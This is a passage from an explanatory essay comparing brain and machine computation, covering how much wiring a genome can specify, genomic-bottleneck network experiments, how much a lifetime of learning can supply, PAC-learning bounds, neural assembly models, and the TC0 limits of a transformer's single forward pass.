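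To test Penrose's claim, we would need evidence about the brain, such as evidence of an uncomputable physical process that affects what neurons do. Savelyev accepts that a machine might imitate a person for any limited period, and says this is consistent with his argument. On that reading, human thought could be uncomputable even if machines solved every problem mathematicians gave them, so the claim doesn't help us predict what AI will be able to do.

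## Wiring built from a genome

The circuits in a non-uniform family can be arbitrary, but a physical process has to build a brain's wiring. Much of that wiring grows before birth from a single cell, whose genome is far too small to contain a list of the brain's connections.

### The genome and the connectome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take four values, which is 2 bits, so the genome holds about 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. Specifying one target among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) does this calculation with slightly rounder numbers and concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain rather than a wiring diagram.

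Encoding the wiring more compactly doesn't make it small enough to fit in the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) considers a table with one bit for every pair of neurons, which would take 10²² bits. Most pairs have no connection, so a list of each neuron's targets is shorter. Ignoring the order of the targets reduces the list to about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, and no format can do much better unless the wiring has some regularity. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that would be some 15,000 times too small.

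The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is an exception. It has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit per pair of neurons takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome holds about 200 million. Its wiring is also largely the same from one worm to the next. Zador says a genome like this can encode a lookup table of connections.

An adult human brain's wiring also contains information from experience and chance. De Domenico points out that random variation in development and gene activity affects the wiring in ways nobody could predict from the genome alone. A rule such as "connect to 1,000 nearby cells at random" is very short, but a list of the connections it happened to produce is long. The exact wiring of one adult might therefore have a description length close to 10¹⁵ bits, even if most of the detail doesn't affect what the person can do.

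The genome also works only inside a cell, which contains the machinery for reading it. The length of a description always depends on the machine that reads it, which here is the egg. Nobody knows how many bits to add for the egg's machinery, but that machinery also builds livers and muscles, so it is unlikely to contain a list of neural connections.

The count doesn't show how much behaviour is innate, since a blank network with a general learning rule would also have a short description. Zador's evidence for innate behaviour comes from animals. Colts walk within hours of birth, and young deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species dig the same kind of burrow as their biological parents. The genome's rules must be able to produce whatever wiring these behaviours need.

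### How growth rules produce circuits

All of an animal's cells have nearly the same genome, but different genes are active in different cells. As cells divide, proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off, producing distinct types of neuron. Each type has its own mix of surface proteins, some of which allow a growing fibre to form a synapse with one type of cell but not with another. *Using Expression Profiles of Caenorhabditis elegans Neurons To Identify Genes* (Baruch, Itzkovitz and colleagues, 2008) found that for many neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, the active genes accurately predict which adjacent neurons will receive their synapses.

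Chemical gradients provide information about position. If a group of cells releases a substance that spreads through the tissue, the substance's concentration falls with distance from them, so identical cells can develop differently depending on where they are. Fibres may also navigate by ancestry. Stan Kerstjens says in *Network assembly through cell division* (2022) that the genome encodes a single compact search method, which fibres use to find genetic relatives of their own neuron.

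Growth produces more connections than the adult brain keeps. Synapses between cells that fire together tend to survive, and many others disappear. This pruning can begin before an animal's eyes open, because waves of spontaneous activity already cross the retina and help organise the visual system.

*Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* (Bauer, Zubler and colleagues, 2014) combines several such processes in a simulation that starts from one precursor cell. A simplified network of genes controls how the cells divide, specialise, migrate, grow fibres and form synapses. The cells develop into a winner-take-all circuit, in which the most active cells suppress the rest.

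Wiring that needs complicated rules may have more drawbacks than benefits. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) compares a model that uses the fruit fly's real visual wiring to models that use scrambled wiring. Unrestricted scrambling improved accuracy but added many long connections, which would take more material and more complex growth rules. Scrambled versions with the same total length of wire did slightly worse than the real wiring.

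### Genetic models of the connectome

Barabási and Barabási (2020), in *A Genetic Model of the Connectome*, give growth rules a precise form. They label each neuron with a string of bits, one for each transcription factor, set to 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent. Since b bits allow 2ᵇ different labels, 37 bits are enough to label every neuron in a human brain uniquely.

A wiring rule then connects every neuron whose label fits one pattern to every neuron whose label fits another. In an example from *Constructing graphs from genetic encodings*, the labels have five bits, and a rule connects all neurons that match 101XX to all those that match 110XX, where X can be either bit. Four neurons match each pattern, so the rule creates 16 connections. Listing these one by one takes 160 bits, at five bits for each end. The rule takes only about 16 bits, because it has ten symbols with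 three possible values each. Changing another digit to X doubles the number of connections without making the rule longer.

If real wiring comes from such rules, a connectome should contain many groups in which every neuron of one set connects to every neuron of another. Barabási and Barabási looked for these groups in the worm and found 173 in which three neurons all connect to the same six. Randomised networks with the same number of connections at each neuron contained about one such group on average. Nearly 95% of the worm's connections belong to at least one group whose size is unusually common.

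The evidence for any particular rule is weaker. Barabási and Barabási derived a six-gene rule from one group of four neurons that all connect to four others. The rule predicted 189 connections across the whole worm, but only 31 of them exist. Of the 158 that don't, 153 are between neurons that never touch, so five failures remain unexplained. But 16 of the 31 correct predictions are in the group used to derive the rule, and the team had data for only 935 of the worm's roughly 20,000 genes.

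The worm's genome has room for a full list of connections, but its cells probably could not use one. Barabási and Barabási calculate that if each neuron stored the addresses of all its targets in its transcription factors, this would take nearly 60% of the worm's transcription factors. A fruit fly would need almost three times as many transcription factors as researchers have found in it.

In mammals, experience changes the wiring so much that rules like these may apply only to classes of neuron. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) suggests describing connections between cell types through the interactions of a smaller number of genes. With 100 cell types and 10 genes, for example, a full table of connection probabilities has 10,000 entries, while 2,100 numbers can describe how strongly each type expresses each gene and how the genes interact. *Genetic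 influences on hub connectivity of the human connectome* provides some support at a large scale, as models of human brain wiring fitted better when they made connections more likely between regions with similar gene activity.

*Decoding Cortical Microcircuits* (2025) and *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) train networks to summarise small parts of the mouse and fly connectomes in a few numbers and to generate new wiring from such numbers. The networks capture typical patterns but don't reproduce every original connection, so they don't establish a description length for the actual wiring.

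### The genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the compression of innate abilities into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck". He suggests that it may be an advantage, because rules too short to record the details of one situation are more likely to work in others. He and his colleagues tested this idea on artificial networks. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, use a large network to perform a task and a small one, which stands for the genome, to generate the large one's weights. The small network receives the binary labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training repeats three steps:

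1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the resulting weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those that the small network generates.

The team then tested the large network with its generated weights, before any further training. The table gives the results for two image-recognition tasks on which random guessing scores 10%.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score after full training without compression |
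|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

In the video game BeamRider, a network with 3.3 million parameters started at nearly full performance even after about 3,500-fold compression. When the team shuffled the generated weights of a digit network, its score fell to 10%. The small network that generated the weights had therefore encoded the position of each weight, not only the typical range of weights.

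These ratios are high partly because the networks were larger than their tasks required. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (Barabási, Beynon and colleagues, 2023) reports that a plain classifier with 7,840 weights scores 93% on the same digits. Shuvaev and colleagues needed 1,973 parameters in their small networks to reach 94%, only about a four-fold reduction from the plain classifier.

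Compression helped with new tasks only in some cases. A network that started with the compressed digit weights learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started with random weights. But compressed weights from the photograph task helped a network learn to read house numbers as quickly as the full weights did. In a simulation of a running cheetah, uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide along on the cheetah's back. Networks with five-fold compression ran normally and adapted faster when the team increased gravity by half. This is the best evidence that a bottleneck can favour general solutions, though five-fold compression is very mild.

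None of these experiments approached a ratio of 600,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible generator grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of neurons, because the labels do. But this is the minimum for telling neurons apart, and a generator that small might not produce useful wiring. They also acknowledge that their method passes what the large network has learned back into the "genome", which real inheritance does not do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant whose generator gives a probability distribution for each weight instead of a fixed value, which makes it more realistic in another way.

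Barabási, Beynon and colleagues made the generator more biological. In their model, neurons sit on a grid, each gene's activity peaks at one point and falls off with distance, and a table of gene interactions sets the connection strengths. The number of parameters depends on the number of genes rather than the number of neurons. With roughly 4,000-fold compression, a network scored over 80% on the digits without direct training of its weights. But a scheme based on random patterns did about as well on this network, so the result isn't evidence for the biological details.

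### Growth as a uniform circuit family

A growth rule corresponds formally to a uniform circuit family, in which a single program can print every circuit. Uniform families of polynomial size compute exactly the problems in P, so if brains belonged to such a family, their wiring would not give them the extra power of P/poly.

A program that wires a brain has to be fast as well as short. One of Zador's examples of a short wiring rule is to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. A program could follow this rule by testing every network of a given size, but that would take longer than an embryo has to develop. Growth rules have to work within months or years, with each cell responding only to its surroundings.

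Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, come close to a uniform family for a version of PARITY. Their network reads a stream of bits and reports, for every k from 2 to N, whether the last k bits contain an odd number of ones. Each time N grows by one, the network gains a module of 20 to 80 neurons. The number of trained parameters grew in proportion to N when the team trained the connections between modules directly, but stayed nearly constant when a small network generated them. With generated connections, the networks reached N = 40. The family still isn't fully uniform. A uniform generator would produce the module for N = 41 with no more training, but the team trained this one further at every stage, along with a new set of output weights.

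Uniformity places no restriction on a single brain. It is a property of an infinite family of circuits, one for each input length, and no such family of brains exists. Any single circuit, however arbitrary, belongs to some uniform family, because a program can store that circuit and print simple ones for all other lengths.

Description length applies to a single finite object, such as one brain's wiring diagram. Almost all wiring diagrams with 86 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ connections have no description much shorter than 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. A brain whose wiring followed from the genome alone would be one of the rare exceptions.

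The size of the genome limits what can be innate. A genome of 6.2 × 10⁹ bits can specify at most 2 to the power of 6.2 × 10⁹ different brains, but there are 2 to the power of 8.6 × 10⁹ yes-or-no functions of 33 bits. Most of those functions therefore can't be innate in any possible animal with a genome of this size. Counting the possible wiring diagrams gives a much looser limit. With 10¹⁴ connections there are about 2 to the power of 2.8 × 10¹⁵ diagrams, enough that this limit rules out most functions only when they have 52 or more input bits.

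No program can compute the description length of every object, so researchers can only set upper limits on it, by producing short descriptions. Description length also counts details that don't matter, such as which of two equivalent neighbours a fibre happened to reach. Shuvaev and colleagues avoid this second problem by scoring a compressed network on how well it does its task, not on how accurately it reproduces the original weights. For a brain, the corresponding quantity is the length of the shortest description of any brain that works as well.

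Evolution also explains how the instructions were found, a step that the definition of P/poly leaves out. According to *The Genomic Code* (2024), evolution compressed the information over many generations, and each new individual inherits and decodes the result.

### Brains of different sizes

Related species with brains of different sizes are the nearest thing in nature to a circuit family. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a human brain has about 1,200 times as many, yet the human genome is only slightly larger than the mouse's. The inputs differ in length too, since the optic nerve has about 50,000 fibres in a mouse and a million in a person. A list of connections would have to grow with the brain, but a growth program might need to change very little. For example, ten more rounds of division by every precursor cell would produce 1,024 times as many neurons.

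But mice and humans differ in more than this. The circuits in a uniform family solve the same problem at different sizes, and only n changes from one circuit to the next. The mouse and human genomes differ in millions of places, some of which affect the brain, and the two species face different problems. Mammals are more like a family with advice, in which a shared program receives a fairly short string for each species. Larger brains may rely on their genomes for less. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that learning matters more in species whose nervous systems are more complex relative to their genomes.

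One generator can produce working networks for bodies of different sizes. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) describes earlier work by Risi and Stanley, whose generator took the leg length of a four-legged walker as input and produced a network to control the walker. The generator also produced working networks for intermediate leg lengths not used during optimisation. The 2026 paper extends the idea to a growing animal by optimising a single generator to produce working wiring at several stages of development. One individual's brain at different ages is closer to a uniform family than the brains of different species are, because the genome stays the same while the network changes. At later ages, though, experience has also begun to alter the wiring.

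## Wiring changed by learning

Experience keeps changing the brain's wiring after the genome's rules have set it up, so a model of "the brain" can describe either an adult brain at a single moment or the learning procedure that produced it. The adult brain at that moment is a network of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with particular strengths, which looks like a very large circuit. The learning procedure may be more like a short program with a very long input: everything the person has seen, heard and done.

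### The adult brain and the learner

Arguments about AI often start with the learning procedure and end with the circuit it produces, or the reverse. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, which at most supports the idea that the learning procedure is short. It doesn't show that human-level AI needs only a small program, because a newborn has the whole genome and can't do algebra. Similarly, nobody could specify the 10¹⁴ connection strengths of an adult brain one by one, but that doesn't rule out building a mind if a learning procedure can set them. In language models, programmers write the training code, which is fairly short, and training sets the billions of weights.

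With the learning procedure, the complete input and a record of every chance event in the brain, we could in principle rerun a life and get the same adult brain. The shortest description of that brain is therefore at most about as long as the descriptions of these three things combined. If the procedure is short, most of what is distinctive about an adult brain has to come from experience or chance.

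### Learned weights as advice

Learned synaptic strengths resemble advice, the extra information that a program receives along with its input in the definition of P/poly. Someone who has memorized the hundred sums of two digits uses the same table for every addition, just as a Turing machine uses the same advice for every input of a given length. In both cases, the information was produced before the input arrived.

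But advice can be any string, including one that no procedure could find. In the halting example, a learner would need a source for the one bit of advice for each length. Watching a machine run for a million steps without halting doesn't settle whether it will halt later, and a teacher could supply the bit only if they already knew it.

Even when the data determine the right weights, finding them may take too long. For example, a few messages, each in plain and encrypted form, can be enough to determine a 128-bit secret key. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. An advice string can contain the key from the start, while a brain has to find its weights with a rule that finishes within a lifetime.

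Advice also comes as a fresh string for every input length, while a person has one set of synapses for inputs of all lengths.

These differences limit what learning can add. If a fast program could generate all the training data and the learning rule were also fast, we could replace the learned weights with a program that generates the data and does the training. The whole system would then be uniform and would solve only problems in P. Real-world data may contain information that no short program could produce, but the learner gains only the information it receives and absorbs.

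### How much a lifetime can supply

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in about 10⁹ bits per second through their senses but act on only about 10. The first number comes mostly from the eye. Each eye has 6 million cone cells, the light receptors for colour vision, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits per second, for a total of about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, because circuits in the retina compress the signal first.

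The second number comes from dividing the information in what people do by the time they take. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English text is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is 10 bits per second. One champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before starting. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in 11.8 bits per second. People memorise binary digits at about 5 bits per second and a deck of cards at about 18. The rates for speech and reading are higher, at roughly 30 to 45.

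At 10 bits per second, a person who learned day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of the synapses at 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, based on 10¹⁴ synapses with 5 bits each. Filling that capacity would take 1.6 million years at 10 bits per second, or six days at the rate at which the senses take in raw data.

Which rate is relevant to learning is therefore a large question, and there are several objections to using the lower one. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower rate includes only information that changes the outcome of a task. If a typist hits the right key slightly harder, the text is the same, so the rate leaves out the extra force. This is reasonable for measuring performance, but a brain might learn from details that don't affect the current task.

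The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that such control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks and memories.

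Zheng and Meister reply to a related objection, that the brain might unconsciously store much more than people can report. In an experiment they cite, kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The range of angles the kittens saw shrank from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning this new range takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The visual system can use the same few bits everywhere, because the statistics of natural scenes are similar in every part of the visual field.

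This example covers only general statistics, but what people learn about particular things may not add much. If someone knew 5,000 faces and each took 1,000 bits, the total would be 5 million bits, which they could learn in six days at 10 bits per second. Skilled movement is harder to estimate, but even if unconscious learning took in 10,000 bits per second, a century of it would fill only about 6% of the synapses' capacity.

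Estimates based on raw input are far too high. Xie and Alanwar cite a calculation by Yann LeCun that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, fifty times the text in the largest training sets. Most of this is repetition. Successive glimpses of a wall, for example, are almost identical. Language supplies much less. By age 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words. At about 5 bits per word, that is at most 2 billion bits, less than the genome holds.

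Experience probably determines far fewer bits than the synapses could store, so much of the detail in an adult's wiring may be random or redundant. This is uncertain because nobody has measured how much information leaves a lasting trace in a brain.

### How many examples a rule needs

The amount of data a learner needs depends on how it writes down its candidate rules. *PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) compares a learner that writes rules as Turing machine programs with one that writes them as Boolean circuits. Both choose the shortest rule consistent with their examples.

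PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner meets it if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule is right on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The number of examples that is enough follows from a short argument:

1. Suppose the correct rule takes L bits to write down. The learner never chooses a longer one, so it chooses from at most 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 rules.
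2. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. A bad rule fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. The probability that any bad rule fits all m examples is therefore less than (2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ.
4. This is below δ once m is at least (1/ε) ln((2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1)/δ), which is roughly (0.7L + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For long rules, the number of examples in this guarantee grows in proportion to the description length L.

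The choice of description can matter a great deal, as it does for PARITY on strings of 1,024 bits. The Turing machine's six rules take well under 100 bits, while the circuit's 4,092 gates take about 28 bits each, or about 115,000 bits in all. The table uses ε = δ = 1%, and its last column gives the time needed to take in the examples at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second.

| Form of the rule | Description length | Examples that are enough | Time at 10 bits per second |
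|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 100 bits | 7,500 | 9 days |
| Circuit | 115,000 bits | 7.9 million | 26 years |

For strings of 2,048 bits, the program and its 7,500 examples stay the same, but the circuit needs about 17 million.

These numbers are guarantees, and a learner may need fewer examples. For instance, a learner that already knew the answer was the parity of some subset of the bits could work out which subset from little more than 1,024 examples, by solving linear equations. Because a gap between two guarantees doesn't prove that the circuit learner needs more data, Pinon and colleagues prove separately that it does for some problems. On these problems, the advantage of programs grows at least nearly as fast as the input length n, even if the programs have to run in polynomial time.

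With no time limit, the advantage can grow as fast as 2ⁿ/n, but the function that proves this is extremely slow to compute. Its program searches through all the functions on n bits until it finds one that no small circuit can approximate, and for n = 10 there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions. If programs must finish within about nᶜ steps, the guarantee can establish an advantage of at most about nᶜ log² n, because a circuit can imitate a fast program with not many more gates than the program has steps.

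Nobody knows whether the advantage of polynomial-time programs ever grows faster than n. Proving that it never does would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science. Using the guarantee to prove that it does would require finding a problem in P whose circuits must grow faster than linearly with n, which nobody has done.

Circuits, by contrast, have almost no advantage over programs. A program can consist of a circuit and a simulator to run it, and the simulator adds only a fixed number of bits. The guarantee therefore requires at most a constant factor more data for a learner that searches programs than for one that searches circuits.

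Pinon and colleagues' results also hold for artificial neural networks, but only for those that have no loops and share no weights. A brain reuses the same synapses at every time step, so running for longer hardly lengthens its description. A learner that adjusts a network with loops can therefore have some of the advantage of a learner that searches programs. The theorems are about the problems that most favour programs, so they don't imply that programs are much better for learning to recognise a cat.

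### Searching programs and training networks

Pinon and colleagues deliberately ignore the time it takes to find the shortest rule. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion billion per second would need about 80,000 years, and each extra bit would double the time. Some programs never halt, so the search also needs a time limit for each one.

Searching for a program is hard because a small change to one usually has an unpredictable effect. If one rule in the PARITY table sends the machine to the wrong state, the machine gets about half of its answers wrong, and the errors give little indication of which rule to fix. In a network of smooth units, a small change to a weight makes a small change to the output. Gradient descent uses this to calculate, for every weight at once, whether raising or lowering it would reduce the error, and then adjusts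 them all slightly in those directions.

A network can also reuse what it has learned, such as a cat detector, in many tasks, whereas a method that compares complete programs treats two programs as separate hypotheses even if both contain the same detector. These are good reasons to search among networks even though programs can have shorter descriptions. It's less clear how far the advantage extends beyond problems such as vision, where the inputs vary smoothly. For example, gradient descent does badly when the answer is the parity of an unknown subset of many bits, because the gradient contains almost no information about which bits matter.

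Some people think the cortex is a universal learning machine, which starts with a general learning procedure and acquires nearly all its specific abilities from experience. They cite experiments on newborn ferrets in which researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. The auditory cortex then developed responses to images. In some blind people who navigate by echoes, the visual cortex processes the echoes.

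The opposing view is that evolution built specialised modules. Its supporters point out that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that damage to one can cause a lasting and specific problem, such as an inability to recognise faces. Defenders of the universal learner answer that a region's job may depend on which inputs reach it first, and that damage to a region also destroys whatever it has learned. The ferret experiments are good evidence that the cortex is flexible, but the rewired cortex gives poorer vision than a normal visual cortex, so its original structure probably matters too.

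A strong version of the universal learning view attributes 99.999% of the information in an adult mind to learning and culture. This looks too high given Zheng and Meister's estimates of at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits from the genome and 3 × 10¹⁰ from a century of learning. If both sources reached their limits, learning would supply about 83%. For learning to supply 99.999%, the genome could contribute no more than about 300,000 bits. This is possible, since most of the genome may have nothing to do with the mind, but nobody has shown that the genome contributes so little.

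If a general learner could use the whole brain for any task, people should be able to learn to look at a page of arithmetic exercises and solve every sum at once, but they can't. The eye's ability to see only a few symbols sharply at a time doesn't explain this, because people can read a page of sums much faster than they can solve them. Each sum takes several steps, but the sums are independent, so a parallel machine could still work on all of them together. Zheng and Meister report the same limit in chess, where even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Whatever learning procedure the brain uses, it doesn't seem able to make all of the brain's hardware available for deliberate thought.

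### Valiant's neuroidal model

Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the final error. It is unclear how that information could reach a synapse, which directly receives only local signals, mainly the activity of the two cells it connects. Two mathematical models show how much local learning rules can do.

Valiant set out the neuroidal model in his 1994 book *Circuits of the Mind*. A neuroid is a threshold gate that can also change its own threshold, its weights and an internal state. These changes depend only on what the neuroid itself contains and receives. The neuroids are randomly connected, and a set of neuroids represents each item, such as a word or an object.

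One basic operation, JOIN, creates a new item C that becomes active whenever A and B are active together. Suppose there are a million neuroids, each pair is connected with probability 1 in 10,000, and each item consists of 100 neuroids. About 1% of the neuroids receive a connection from A, and about 1% receive one from B, so roughly 100 receive both. If A and B fire together, each of these 100 can detect from its own inputs that both items are active, and set its weights and threshold so that it will fire for this combination in future. These neuroids become C, which is about as large as A and B, so the network can join it to other items in turn.

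A second operation, LINK, makes one item's activity trigger another's. JOIN acts as an AND gate on items, and linking both A and B to C gives an OR gate. If inhibition supplies NOT, an initially randomly wired network can form a Boolean circuit through experience. The genome would need to specify only the connection probability and the local rules.

### The assembly calculus

Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed a similar model, the assembly calculus, in 2020. *Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* (2021) describes an assembly as a large set of neurons whose joint firing corresponds to thinking of an object, idea, episode or word. The model divides the brain into areas of n neurons with random connections. At each step, the k neurons in an area that receive the most input fire and inhibition silences the rest, where k is much smaller than n. Synapses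 between neurons that fire in succession get stronger.

The basic operation, projection, copies an assembly x from area A into area B:

1. The neurons of x fire, and the k neurons in B with the most input fire in response.
2. At the next step, B receives input both from x and from its own neurons that have just fired, so a partly different set of k neurons wins.
3. The synapses onto each winning set get stronger, which makes its members more likely to win again.
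4. After repeated firing, the winning set almost stops changing and becomes a stable assembly y. From then on, y fires whenever x does.

*A Biologically Plausible Parser* (2021) reports that, with random wiring, this process converges with high probability. The speed and stability depend on the rule for strengthening synapses, and *Effects of Plasticity Functions on Neural Assemblies* (2021) studies several such rules. Other operations build on projection. Reciprocal projection also creates connections from y back to x. Association ties two assemblies more closely when they fire at the same time, and pattern completion activates a whole assembly from part of it. Merge forms a new assembly with connections to and from two existing ones, much as a phrase combines two words.

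*A Biologically Plausible Parser* says that together these operations can carry out any "space-bounded" computation, meaning anything a Turing machine can do with a limited amount of tape. It also calls a variant of the system Turing-complete, but only in this bounded sense. The limit depends on n and k. If each symbol on the tape needed its own assembly, with no shared neurons, an area could hold about n/k symbols. With 10 million neurons and assemblies of 3,000, that is about 3,300 symbols, or roughly a page of text.

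The parser turns a sentence into a tree of grammatical relations. For "man saw", the assembly for "man" projects into an area for subjects. The assembly for "saw" then projects into an area for verbs, which also receives input from the subject assembly, so the new verb assembly has connections to its subject. The program recovers the tree by following these connections. *Center-Embedding and Constituency in the Brain* (2022) extends the approach to sentences nested inside other sentences. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) applies assemblies to dividing speech into segments and classifying its sounds.

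The assembly calculus is good evidence that general computation doesn't need carefully designed wiring. Random connections, inhibition and a local learning rule are enough in principle, and all three have short descriptions. The calculus is weaker evidence about how brains learn programs. The parser starts with ready-made assemblies for words, and its designers chose when to inhibit or release each area. The result about general computation shows that, for any program that fits in the available space, some sequence of operations can carry it out, but a brain would still have to learn that sequence.

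*Assemblies of neurons learn to classify well-separated distributions* points out that the original assembly calculus had no command for learning, and makes some progress towards adding one. After the model receives examples from several categories, it forms assemblies that represent them, provided the categories differ clearly enough. The calculus doesn't yet have a general method for learning a procedure such as addition from examples, which is a much harder problem than learning to tell categories apart.

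## Serial depth in brains and language models

To carry out a procedure such as long addition, a person takes many steps, each of which depends on the one before. One argument about language models is that they cannot take enough of these steps:

1. In one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0, the class for threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size. A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token.
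2. Some tasks probably lie outside TC0.
3. People can do some of these tasks.
4. Language models therefore cannot match people.

### One forward pass

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. The last layer's output gives a probability for each possible next token.

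A longer text adds positions to every layer but doesn't add layers. Threshold circuits can multiply, divide and add up many numbers in constant depth, so they can imitate one layer, and therefore any fixed number of layers, in constant depth. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* proves a version of this and suggests that any network that is equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

The proof assumes that each number in the network has around log n bits when the input has n tokens, which is enough to identify any position in the text. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens, which requires 11 bits, and real models use 16 or 32. With unlimited precision, a single number could store an entire tape, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, and the proof would no longer work. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues describe a different problem with constant precision in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers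 Express?* In a long enough text, attention can't spread evenly over all the positions, because each one's share rounds down to zero.

The theorem also limits the network's width. Each token has a fixed number of values, so the network grows only polynomially with the length of the text. This limit matters because a shallow network of exponential size could contain a lookup table with every answer.

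Finally, the input must be able to grow without limit. Strobl and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a fixed maximum length would make every problem finite and erase the differences between many classes. They add that the maximum keeps rising in practice and had reached 128,000 tokens with GPT-4 Turbo.

A prompt can make up for some of the network's limitations. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* constructs a transformer that reads the description of a constant-depth threshold circuit and evaluates that circuit on an input. A transformer can therefore solve any problem in non-uniform TC0 if it is given a suitable polynomial-length prompt as advice for each input length.

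### Tracking five objects

Keeping track of five objects while someone swaps them is a standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC0. If the objects start in the order a, b, c, d, e, swapping the first and second gives b, a, c, d, e, and then swapping the second and fifth gives b, e, c, d, a. The task is to determine whether the objects are back in their original order after n swaps.

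This is easy for a finite automaton, which needs one state for each of the 120 possible orders. But Strobl and colleagues cite a 1989 proof by David Barrington that the task is among the hardest in NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows as log n. If the task were in TC0, the two classes would be equal, which most researchers doubt but nobody has disproved. Barrington's theorem covers all rearrangements of five objects, but the version with swaps is just as hard because four swaps or fewer can produce any rearrangement. Phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" have a similar structure, because each relation changes which person the phrase refers to.

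The depth the task requires grows very slowly with the number of swaps. A circuit can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so 20 rounds are enough for about a million swaps. If a transformer could use one layer for each round, 20 layers would be enough, and each further layer would double the number of swaps it could handle. If TC0 and NC1 differ, any given transformer must fail on long enough sequences. But we can't tell from the theorem how long those sequences must be, and they could be far longer than any person could track.

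*The Parallelism Tradeoff* lists other tasks that are probably outside TC0, including solving systems of linear equations, planning, and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Most of these claims again depend on unproved assumptions. One that doesn't concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table in much the same way as a determinant. Calculating it is known to be outside uniform TC0. This doesn't help the argument against language models, because every known method for calculating permanents takes exponential time, and people can't calculate large ones either.

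TC0 is also a poor guide to what transformers learn, because training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. TC0 contains PARITY, and Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer that recognises it. But in experiments that Strobl and colleagues describe, trained transformers failed to learn PARITY even for strings of 2 to 50 bits, though they did learn to tell whether a string has more ones than zeros.

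### The hundred-step rule

People can follow five objects through many swaps, but they do it by watching one swap at a time. It is fairer to compare one forward pass with what a person can do at a glance.

Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard's hundred-step rule limits how deep that computation can be. *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) explains the rule with tasks that take people about half a second, such as naming a picture or deciding whether a sound is an English noun. A neuron takes a few milliseconds per step, so the brain must finish in about 100 steps. The best AI programs of the time were less general and needed millions of steps.

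Half a second of brain activity, unrolled into a circuit, therefore has a depth of about 100. To ask whether this computation is in TC0, we have to imagine a family of brains in which the number of neurons grows polynomially with the length of the input while the time stays at half a second. The depth would then be constant, so the family would be in TC0, like a transformer's forward pass. This would hold even if each neuron needed a small circuit instead of one gate, since that only multiplies the depth by a constant. If the swap task lies outside TC0, no brain in this family could solve long versions of it in half a second. Real people can't look at a printed list of 200 swaps and work out the final order in that time either.

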